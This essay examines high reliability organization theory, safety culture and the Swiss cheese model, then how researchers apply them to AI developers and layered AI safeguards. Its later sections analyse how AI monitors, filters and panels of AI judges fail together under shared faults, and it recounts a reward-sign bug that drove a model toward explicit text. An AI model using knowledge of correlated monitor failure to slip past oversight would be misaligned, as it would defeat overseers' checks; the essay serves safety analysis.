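# High reliability organizations, safety culture and the Swiss cheese model in AI development

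## What are these ideas, and how well have they held up in their own industries?

The ideas of high reliability organizations, safety culture and the Swiss cheese model came out of the study of industrial accidents in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly in nuclear power, aviation and the military. A high reliability organization (HRO) runs complex, hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Safety culture is the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety in practice. In the Swiss cheese model, devised by the British psychologist James Reason, an organization's defenses are slices with holes in them, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some AI researchers now apply these ideas to the companies that build advanced AI. They argue that whether AI causes accidents depends on how its developers organize and run themselves,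 as well as on the technology. Because they rely on the older industries for the argument's authority, it matters how well the ideas have worked there.

### Normal accidents

Much of this literature is an argument with the American sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory began with one accident. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost the flow of water that carried away its heat. Backup pumps started, but someone had left valves shut in their pipes, and no water got through. A relief valve then opened to let off pressure and stuck open, draining coolant from the reactor, while a light in the control room made it look as if the valve had closed. The operators saw water rising in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure, and feared it would fill completely. They cut back the emergency injection of water, as they had been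 trained to. Over half the core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

Three of the four equipment failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four on its own. Together they produced a situation that nobody in the room understood. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow traced this to two properties of the plant. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. Tight coupling means that the parts are linked so directly that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it breaks, everyone can see why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a late decision rarely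 hurts anyone. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that in such a system an accident is inevitable even if everyone does their job. He called such accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, though he expected them to be rare.

There had been warnings before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same kind of valve failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling water. The reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity and wasn't damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo asking the company to alert its customers, but the memo was still circulating when the Three Mile Island reactor melted down. A presidential commission blamed a failure of communication. Perrow was less sure in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, because utilities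 were sending the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year and the one that mattered could be identified only in hindsight.

Perrow also saw a dilemma that management could not fix. Tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time to consult, but complex systems need decentralized control because only the people nearest the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. He doubted that one organization could do both, and concluded that society should redesign, scale back or abandon the technologies with the greatest potential for catastrophe.

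The theory explains few accidents. Perrow excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which he blamed on large, avoidable mistakes. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins concluded in 2001 that even Three Mile Island did not fit the theory. Perrow's one numerical forecast is hard to check. In 1981 he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in the history of American nuclear power and expected about sixteen more within five years. No American commercial reactor melted down in the next four decades, but his count included near accidents.

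### The reply from the flight deck

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that some organizations with both of Perrow's dangerous properties were doing much better than his theory implied. They chose to study the federal air traffic control system, the power operations of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and later added the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) describes researchers going to sea for five to ten days at a time over three years, learning the jobs and typing up notes every few hours.

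*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reported that the aircraft carrier USS *Enterprise* had just made its 250,000th arrested landing, with no record of losing an aircraft because the arresting gear was set wrongly. Each landing requires sailors to set four separate engines that brake the aircraft, so they had made about a million settings. The ship had this record even though almost all of a carrier's crew changes every forty months or so and many officers are new to their posts. Experienced chiefs guessed that the whole fleet had seen six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years.

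The team's explanation addresses Perrow's dilemma. The ship follows a steep hierarchy in routine times, but authority shifts during flight operations, when even the lowest-ranked sailor on the deck can halt operations without asking anyone. That sailor has a duty to do so if something looks wrong and suffers no penalty for a mistaken call. The organization therefore alternates between centralized and decentralized control, which Perrow had thought difficult and perhaps impossible.

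Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, reduced such observations to five habits that are now the standard description of an HRO. The first is a preoccupation with failure. A sailor who reported losing a tool on deck received a commendation, even though the report grounded every aircraft. The second is a reluctance to simplify. In an example from Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, staff at Diablo Canyon remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor worked out every way the plant can fail. The third is sensitivity to operations, which means close attention to what is happening now. As many as a dozen people around a carrier listen in while crews set the braking engines, and react to anything that sounds out of place. The fourth is a commitment to resilience, which shows in units that normally work below capacity so that they can take over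 the tasks of a unit that fails. The fifth is deference to expertise, which means that whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision, regardless of rank.

### Safety culture and reporting without blame

The nuclear industry turned to the idea of "safety culture" after the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used the term in its report on the accident and made it a basic management principle in 1988, but left its meaning open. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. Regulators still cite this definition.

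This definition has some concrete implications. A plant's operator should have a written policy that puts safety above production schedules, enough staff to work without undue haste, and an internal safety unit that reports to senior management. The attitudes are harder to assess. The advisory group expected every manager to respond that "this is what we do already", and it warned that people can follow good procedures mechanically. It therefore proposed looking for visible signs of the underlying attitudes, and it attached a list of questions for organizations to ask themselves. Seven years later, IAEA (1998) still described the definition as widely known but its practical applications as poorly summarized.

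Aviation had a more practical answer to one part of the problem, which was getting warnings like the Davis-Besse memo to the people who needed them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of errors and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, then circulates alerts and makes the reports available to researchers. In exchange for a report, the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the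 person reported it within ten days. Calling the system "no-blame" is a slight exaggeration, since the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Such a system is good at finding hazards, but it can't measure how common they are because people choose what to report. A rise in reports may even be a good sign. Weick and colleagues drew on a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson in which the better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors. Their nurses were more willing to talk about mistakes.

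### Reason's slices

Reason developed the Swiss cheese model in his book *Human Error* (1990) and published his best-known short account of it in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in 2000. He contrasted two ways of explaining an accident. Investigators can look for the person who slipped, forgot or broke a rule, or they can accept that people make mistakes and ask why the defenses failed. Those defenses include alarms, physical barriers, procedures and trained staff. In the model, each one is a slice of cheese with holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice has no hole in the same place.

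In Reason's account, the holes have two sources. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually immediate and short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers or managers created earlier, and they can lie hidden for years until other events expose them. Some latent conditions, such as understaffing or time pressure, also provoke active failures. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes and latent conditions to the swamp where they breed, and argued that draining the swamp works better than swatting mosquitoes one at a time.

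*Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) recounts in detail the Cerro Grande fire of May 2000, which fits the Swiss cheese model well. The National Park Service planned to burn 300 acres of New Mexico hillside to remove fuel that could feed a larger fire. The first defense was a rating of how difficult the burn would be. The burn's leader used a scale he had found online, on which the top score for each hazard was 3 instead of 5, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed the error. This scale rated the burn as low to moderate in complexity. The correct scale would have rated it moderate to high, which would have required more firefighters, and the leader was not qualified to run a high-complexity burn.

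The next defense was a reserve crew. The Park Service believed it could call on one at any time, while the dispatch office believed it could release one only after a fire had officially escaped. Neither side discovered the disagreement until the reserve crew was needed. On the night of the burn, the crew could not put out the inner edge of its control line, and the leader decided to let that edge burn. Around midnight he sent an exhausted crew down the mountain, leaving six people. At three in the morning he asked for twenty fresh firefighters, and the dispatcher told him to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. Help arrived at eleven, along with a helicopter that had no water bucket. The fire escaped two hours later. On the Sunday, winds of up to 50 miles an hour drove it into Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes. The decisions made that night were active failures, though reasonable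 ones given what the crew knew. The wrong scale and the unnoticed disagreement were latent conditions that existed before the burn began.

People inside an organization can also stop noticing a visible hole. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process "normalization of deviance": a departure from safety norms comes to seem normal because nothing bad has followed. People take each uneventful repetition as evidence that the departure is safe. This happened in the launches before the loss of *Challenger*, the case from which Vaughan drew the idea.

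### Do organizations like this exist?

Perrow pointed out that accident investigators blame the conditions they find at the scene, but nobody checks how many other plants have the same conditions and no accident. The HRO studies have the opposite gap. The Berkeley group selected organizations it already believed to be highly reliable and never compared them with similar organizations that had failed. It could therefore describe what a carrier crew does, but not show which of those practices keep the aircraft from crashing. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, concedes that most research in the field "still selects on the dependent variable". She tells an apocryphal story about an army gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with a fist held out. A veteran explained that he was holding the horses, which the army no longer used. Roberts suspects that some of the practices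 researchers have recorded in HROs likewise no longer serve a purpose.

The carrier study contains one rough natural experiment. One ship had its pre-deployment training cut by two weeks to save money, and Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks to crew and equipment rise. That is decent evidence that continual training matters, although it comes from a single ship. The same paper mentions in a note that the *Enterprise* had recently run aground off San Diego, perhaps partly because of an overloaded exercise, so an HRO can have a serious accident. The navy submarine USS *Greeneville* sank a Japanese fishing vessel in 2001 after members of its crew failed to question their captain. An article in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2003), described the boat as going from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". If an organization can lose the status that quickly,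 and observers can tell only once something has gone wrong, the theory has a problem, because the label predicts very little.

The political scientist Scott Sagan put the theory to a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The US nuclear weapons command looked like an ideal HRO because it had money, discipline, constant training and layers of backup, and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Sagan went through its records to see which theory fitted better, and found a string of near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

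In another case, the air force had, as a safety measure, kept a bomber circling near its early warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that commanders would know whether a sudden silence from the base meant an attack or a broken line. In January 1968 that bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four thermonuclear bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, or if a bomb had exploded, headquarters would have lost the radar and its backup at the same moment, just as it would have in an attack. Sagan also found that military units protected their own interests after such events, so the command often failed to learn from them.

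How much this damages HRO theory depends on how one interprets a near miss. An HRO theorist can answer that the fighters did not take off and that the command never lost control of a weapon in a way that led to a nuclear explosion. Sagan replies that luck was partly responsible. His cases at least refute the stronger claim that good organization makes such systems close to safe, and the Thule crash shows that an extra safeguard can create a new danger.

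In 2009 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues made a different criticism, that reliability and safety are separate properties. In engineering, reliability means that a component does what its specification requires. Safety means the absence of unacceptable losses, and a system can have either without the other. Leveson often cites the *Mars Polar Lander*, which probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and cut the engines. The legs and the software each did what their designers had specified, so making them more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

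Leveson and her colleagues also argued that the Berkeley group had studied easier cases than it believed, because the organizations were not very tightly coupled. The group's own writing partly supports this. Rochlin and colleagues acknowledged that air traffic controllers deliberately keep a wide safety margin, with fixed five-mile gaps between aircraft. A deck crew that can stop flight operations also has some slack, until the aircraft overhead run short of fuel.

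The HRO researchers have answered their critics, and some of their answers are good. La Porte, in a 1994 response that Bourrier recounts, denied that he and Perrow had ever been rivals and called the Berkeley work a follow-up to Perrow's. Rochlin disliked the label "high reliability organization" because it suggested that a group had reached a fixed standard, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. The Berkeley group never counted NASA as an HRO and did not set out to advise anyone. The dispute over Leveson's first point is partly about wording, since Rochlin's criteria for an HRO mention safety alongside reliability and rule out trading safety for output. Weick and colleagues hold that attentive people loosen tight coupling by interrupting a process before it gets out of control. If so, the crew created the slack on a flight deck, but no one has found a clear way to distinguish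 that from slack that was there from the start.

### What happened when others copied them

Better evidence would come from ordinary organizations that adopted these methods and then measured the results. Hospitals have tried this most often, although Bourrier doubts that health care will ever be an HRO. Stephen Muething and colleagues described one of the better-documented programs, at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, in *Pediatrics* in 2012. The hospital trained staff in error prevention, reorganized its safety management, changed how it investigated incidents, publicized the lessons and added specific measures in high-risk areas. It tracked serious safety events, which are departures from expected care that cause a patient significant harm. The rate fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 adjusted patient-days, and the average time between events grew from about 19 days to 55.

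That is a large improvement, and rare, serious harm is the right thing to measure. But the study compared one hospital before and after the changes, with no comparison group. The hospital's own staff decided which events counted as serious, and the hospital changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which of them helped. Its safety culture survey scores got worse in the first year before they improved. Muething and colleagues called for studies across several hospitals.

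Research on safety culture is more extensive and consists mostly of surveys of "safety climate", which ask workers how seriously their employer takes safety. Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick are sympathetic to the idea, but in *Doing No Harm* they judged the available models of safety culture too crude for the problem in health care. The most useful check on the surveys is a 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, which found that workplaces with better climate scores had fewer injuries. But past injuries predicted climate scores better than climate scores predicted later injuries, and the longer the period over which a study counted injuries, the weaker the prediction became. A good score may therefore be partly a result of having had few injuries so far. The injuries in these studies were also mostly everyday ones, and a workplace where few people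 fall off ladders will not necessarily avoid an explosion.

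## What is the argument that AI accidents depend on how developers are run?

The fullest case for applying these ideas to AI comes from three researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe into four groups: people misusing it, developers racing one another, organizations having accidents, and AI systems escaping human control. Their section on accidents draws on the industrial research, and its argument runs roughly like this:

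1. Catastrophic accidents happen even when nobody intends harm and no rival is forcing the pace.
2. Scientists understand AI less well than they understand reactors or rockets, and the AI industry has looser standards.
3. AI developers therefore cannot prevent every accident, and should concentrate on keeping accidents from cascading into catastrophes.
4. The way people run an organization affects whether its accidents cascade.

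The argument's conclusion is that the risk of an AI catastrophe depends partly on how developers organize and run themselves, and that they can lower it by doing this better.

The evidence for the first premise is four disasters between 1979 and 1986: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, *Challenger*, and an anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people.

The comparison with reactors and rockets is easy to defend. Nuclear engineers work from established theory and test their components to extremes, whereas AI researchers often can't explain why a design choice worked, even afterwards, and models can develop new abilities that nobody predicted. A long run of success also doesn't rule out a simple flaw. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do, had a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently. Some of the other examples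 are weaker. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and within four years he was running the first reactor. This shows that experts misjudge when a technology will arrive, but it isn't evidence about whether the technology will have accidents.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their claim that organization matters on HRO research and safety culture, so their claim inherits the gaps in that evidence. In one heading, they go further than their premise needs and state that organizations with a strong safety culture "can successfully avoid catastrophes". They are more careful in the text below it, where they write that HRO practices are "not a panacea" and that developers will have to go beyond them to deal with the new risks of AI. One addition they propose is a "security mindset", a habit from computer security of asking how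 an attacker might deliberately make a system fail.

One of their examples of poor safety culture is doubtful. They repeat a former launch officer's claim that, until 1977, the US Air Force kept the codes that unlocked its nuclear missiles set to eight zeros. *Organizational Risks*, a version of the section posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites for this an article headlined "Air Force Swears: Our Nuke Launch Code Was Never '00000000'".

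### A training run with nobody awake

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes the main example of a real AI accident, which happened at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model on people's judgments of its writing. The training rewarded the model for text that people would rate highly and penalized it for drifting too far from natural language. While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote fluently while being trained to get the lowest possible ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced only that kind of text, even when given an innocent opening.

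The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested a remedy from Toyota's factories, the Andon cord, which a worker pulls to stop the production line. With something similar, any of the people rating the text could have stopped the run. This remedy resembles the aircraft carrier rule that lets the lowest-ranked sailor halt flight operations, and it is the example's best support for the view that organization matters.

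Hendrycks and colleagues describe the output as "hate-filled and sexually explicit", but the original account mentions only sexually explicit text. The accident caused no reported harm. It shows that a small coding error can reverse a model's behavior overnight, but it is little evidence of whether good management would contain an accident in a system already in use.

### The overruled risk officer

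The paper uses an invented story to show how a weak safety culture might end in catastrophe. An AI company has hired a chief risk officer only because regulation requires one. The officer warns that the company's last model was worryingly good at hacking and that its safeguards may not hold for a stronger one. The other executives disagree, and one points out that competitors have done much less. The officer reluctantly signs off.

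A few months after release, police arrest an inexperienced hacker who used the model to attack a large bank and got further than anyone had before. The company blocks that kind of help but changes nothing fundamental. When the officer asks to delay the next model, the chief executive replies that the last warning "turned out to be fine". The officer resigns but cannot explain why in public, because every employee has signed a non-disparagement agreement. A more agreeable successor approves the next model, and terrorists use it to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems.

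The story illustrates a mechanism clearly, though it isn't evidence. The attack on the bank was a near miss, but the executives took it as proof that their safeguards worked, which is normalization of deviance. The remark about competitors also introduces rivalry into an example meant to show a risk that exists without it.

### When safety work makes AI more dangerous

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that safety research should improve safety relative to general capabilities, and that developers should measure both before they call something a safety advance. This demand has no real counterpart in the older industries. A better valve makes a reactor safer without making it more powerful, but AI research often makes a model both safer and more capable. For example, companies commonly train models to satisfy users' preferences, which makes the models less likely to produce toxic language.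 But users also prefer clever assistants, so the training improves reasoning, planning and coding as well, and a more capable model can do more damage. Methods for detecting dangerous behavior hidden inside a model would meet the standard, because they don't make the model better at tasks such as writing code.

They claim that most organizations instead rely on intuition and appeals to authority, though they offer no survey as evidence. They also warn against "safetywashing", or overstating a commitment to safety. A company might advertise its commitment while employing very few people to reduce risk, or present better reasoning as better adherence to human values.

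The demand is a sensible check on such claims, but it is incomplete as a rule for choosing research because the authors do not specify how large a gain in safety would justify a given gain in capabilities. They also accept that more capable systems may be more reliable, in which case some of the gain in capabilities is itself a gain in safety.

### What developers should do

Several of the proposals place the burden of proof on the developer. Before a company starts training a system, it should have to give positive evidence that its plans are safe, since hazards can arise during training. The company would predict what the system will be able to do, explain how it will monitor, release and secure the system, and show that its procedures for later decisions are sound. Red teams, testers who look for ways to make a system misbehave, would help, but the authors doubt that outsiders can find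 every problem that the company could.

A chief risk officer, a common post in finance, would review decisions to train or release a system so that they do not depend on a chief executive's whims. An internal audit team would check whether the company's risk management works and would report directly to the board, to stay independent of the managers it checks. Companies should also prepare for accidents that happen anyway. They should release systems in stages, so that they can fix failures before many people suffer from them, and, like HROs, have response plans that assign roles and set out what to do after a cyberattack or when an AI system behaves destructively.

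The authors suggest that at least 30 percent of a company's research scientists should work on safety, because researchers were publishing about fifty papers on general AI capabilities for every paper on AI safety. The 30 percent is a round number, not a calculated one, and a company could reach it by relabeling capabilities research as safety research.

The proposal for a risk officer most needs strengthening, because the company in the story had one. Hendrycks and colleagues would have the officer review important decisions, but they don't give the officer the power to stop them. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) call for safety staff who can delay or halt a release, and whom managers under pressure to ship cannot overrule. At NASA, even including safety staff in the discussion would have been an improvement. The Presidential Commission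 on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call on the night before the launch.

Under the proposed staged release, developers would hold back more powerful systems until current ones "have proven to be safe over time", but a record without accidents can lull an organization into accepting a hazard. Barkett and colleagues suggest a better rule, which requires fresh evidence of safety at each stage and does not count a good record as proof.

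### An earlier version, for those who use AI

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied HRO research to AI five years before Hendrycks and colleagues did, but he focused on the organizations that deploy AI, not those that build it. He argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system together must work as an HRO. He took this partly from the US Navy, which adopted HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner.

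He drew three lessons. Designers should build HRO habits into the AI, so that it watches for anomalies and near misses and passes problems to the person best able to handle them. The AI should also monitor the human team for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations. Finally, nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable.

Dietterich's example for the last of these is face recognition. Across 15 deployments at public events, police in South Wales found 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alarms were wrong. He thought careful human checks could make the false alarms manageable. But an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time for such checks, and no organizational design is likely to provide that time.

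Dietterich's version stays closer to the original research, which studied people operating technology. It also gives a clear reason to refuse a particular use. But it would not have helped with OpenAI's reversed reward, which went wrong before anyone deployed the model. It also doesn't address the possibility that the AI is the team member that most needs watching, which is a central worry for Hendrycks and colleagues.

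### Can accidents be inevitable and catastrophes avoidable?

In their 2023 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues draw on both sides of an old dispute about industrial accidents. They take from Perrow the claim that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, and from the HRO researchers the claim that some organizations avoid catastrophe. They try to reconcile the two by arguing that small failures will happen, but a well-run organization can stop them from growing into catastrophes.

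That is not a contradiction, but whether it is true of AI depends on tight coupling, which the authors leave out of their summary of Perrow. Tighter coupling gives people less chance to stop a cascade. The authors do later recommend loose coupling and designs that fail in the least harmful way. Both change the system's structure, which is where Perrow thought the remedy lay, and much of the reconciliation between him and the HRO researchers depends on them.

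The separation works well for the reversed reward, because the model was still in training and the researchers could discard it. A leak is harder to fit because, as the authors themselves point out, anyone can copy a stolen model and its developer would find it almost impossible to get back. If the model were dangerous enough, the accident and the catastrophe would be nearly the same event, so the developer would have to prevent the leak.

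Both sides could be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that one accident in a hundred turns into a catastrophe, and that accidents are independent. Over a hundred accidents, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If better management cuts the rate to one in a thousand, the chance over the same number of accidents falls to about 10 percent. Good organization could therefore make a very large difference, but Perrow's conclusion would still hold if accidents continued for long enough.

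The authors do not apply the distinction consistently. In their ideal future, AI companies have very few notable small failures, which they take as a sign of a strong safety culture. This conflicts with HRO research. Dietterich notes that HROs treat an absence of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough, and the better-led hospital units in Edmondson's study reported more errors. A company that aimed for few reported failures would give its staff a reason not to report them.

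### Was *Challenger* a disaster without competition?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that catastrophes happen even without rivalry, and their first example is *Challenger*. They write that the launch went ahead "despite the absence of competitive pressure", since the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by 1986. They cite Diane Vaughan's history of the decision, but her account is rather different from theirs.

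The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Engineers had found eroded rings after earlier flights. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, warned NASA that the cold expected the next morning might stop the rings from sealing. NASA managers resisted the warning, Thiokol's managers gave way, and the launch went ahead. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard.

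Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she began studying the Challenger accident by looking for misconduct. The presidential commission had described managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule, but she found in NASA's records that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. Each time the O-rings came back damaged, engineers analyzed the damage and classed it as an acceptable risk, and after a successful flight that judgment became a precedent. The engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves prepared the earlier risk assessments. NASA had a four-level review to catch such problems, but arguments that took a day at the lowest level were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

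Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly, did not accept this, and told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) put more blame on individuals, citing years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractor. If Vaughan is right, though, several of the proposals for AI companies look weaker, because audits and formal reviews can end up approving a hazard that everyone involved already regards as normal.

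All these accounts agree that NASA was under pressure. It was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, and the Presidential Commission found that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained it. Technicians took parts from one shuttle to use in another, and some contract staff worked 72 hours a week or more. One manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on their joints, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea. The commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pushed for this launch, but the House Committee concluded that the drive for more flights had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations".

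NASA was under competitive pressure before the Challenger disaster. The House Committee noted that Congress and the administration had wanted "internationally competitive flight costs", and Vaughan writes that NASA was competing for federal money as well as for supremacy in space. But no competitor was about to beat NASA to anything in January 1986, so a disaster can happen without a race. The premise that Challenger happened without competitive pressure is therefore partly right if it refers only to rivalry, in which someone else may get there first, and not to production pressure, which comes from schedules, budgets and customers. The Sverdlovsk leak is not a clear example of an accident without competitive pressure either, since a Soviet military laboratory during the Cold War had rivals too.

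The argument needs only a weaker version of the premise, that organizations can have catastrophic accidents even without a race. If that is true, ending the race between AI companies, for example by merging their work into one international project, would not by itself make that project safe, because it would still have deadlines and a budget.

The history of *Challenger* also suggests a limit to what a company can achieve by reforming itself. Vaughan traced the production pressure to decisions in Congress and the White House, and argued that replacing NASA's managers would not be enough, because their successors would face the same pressures. Her 1996 book predicted another accident, and in February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a race could make organizational risks worse, for instance by leading a company to spend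 less on security. Barkett and colleagues treat commercial competition and the rivalry between the United States and China as the main sources of production pressure on AI developers. They concede that the evidence so far, such as the resignations of safety researchers, fits both an industry drifting toward failure and one learning under difficult conditions.

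## Do layers of safeguards protect against AI accidents if they can fail together?

AI developers mostly prepare for accidents by using several safeguards, so that one failure does not cause disaster. Engineers call this defense in depth, and the Swiss cheese model has become the usual way to draw it. The 2023 paper from the Center for AI Safety includes such a drawing, with safety culture, red teaming, anomaly detection, information security and transparency as suggested slices. It recommends that the slices have different strengths and weaknesses.

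The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from over 100 experts, includes a similar diagram and describes defense in depth as "layers of independent safeguards". A company might train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter both what users type and what the model writes, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. Other layers lie outside the company, such as controls on the materials for a biological weapon. The report compares the approach to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection.

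OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans for preventing misuse (Dung and Mai, 2025, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*). Few accounts of defense in depth quantify its benefit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers without stating how much each one helps.

### What a layer is worth

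Suppose each safeguard misses one dangerous event in ten. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the same event is the product of their separate chances, so two safeguards together miss one event in a hundred, and ten miss one in ten billion. If the ten are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, together they miss one event in ten, the same as a single safeguard.

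Real safeguards fall between these extremes. A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards at once for one shared reason, such as a power cut that stops every pump. Nuclear risk analysts estimate its effect with a number called the beta factor, β, which is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a shared cause. If each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

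P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The term βp is the chance that a shared cause defeats everything at once. The other term is the chance that all the safeguards happen to fail separately. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), β is typically 1 to 10 percent for well-designed redundant equipment. With *p* at 10 percent and β at 5 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures share a cause |
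|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.501% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.5001% |

All five safeguards fail together in about one in 200 events, roughly 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a sixth barely helps, because it does nothing about the shared cause. Halving β would roughly halve the risk. After about the third safeguard, a developer therefore gains more by making its safeguards differ from one another than by adding more.

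To make safeguards less likely to fail together, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, recommends protection systems that measure different physical quantities, use different technologies or run on separate power supplies. For AI, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends safeguards that rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component does not defeat them all.

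The weak point in the calculation is the 5 percent beta factor, which comes from industrial equipment. Beta factors are higher when components share a design, an environment or maintenance, and AI safeguards often share a great deal. A company may build its model, filters and monitors from the same family of models. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, assume rather than measure a value of 90 percent for an AI auditor from the same family as the system it checks. At that value, five safeguards would all fail in 9 percent of cases, which is hardly better than one safeguard alone.

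### How much do AI safeguards share?

An old software experiment gives reason to doubt that developing safeguards separately is enough to make them fail independently. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who criticized HRO theory, and John Knight studied 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later theorists explained that this can happen even when programs share no code, because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle.

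AI reviewers also seem to fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of judges and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If ρ is 0.5, no number of judges is equivalent to more than two independent ones.

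*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) reports simulations of panels of three AI reviewers, in which two wrong votes were enough to approve something unsafe. The panels failed in about 1 percent of cases or fewer when their shared inputs were sound, but in 82 to 99.6 percent when the researchers introduced a shared fault, such as a bad observation or a broken tool. These results show how badly a panel can fail once a shared fault occurs, but not how often such faults occur in practice, because the researchers introduced them deliberately.

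Dung and Mai asked the same question about alignment techniques, which are ways of training or designing AI to behave as people intend. They used argument rather than experiments to score seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

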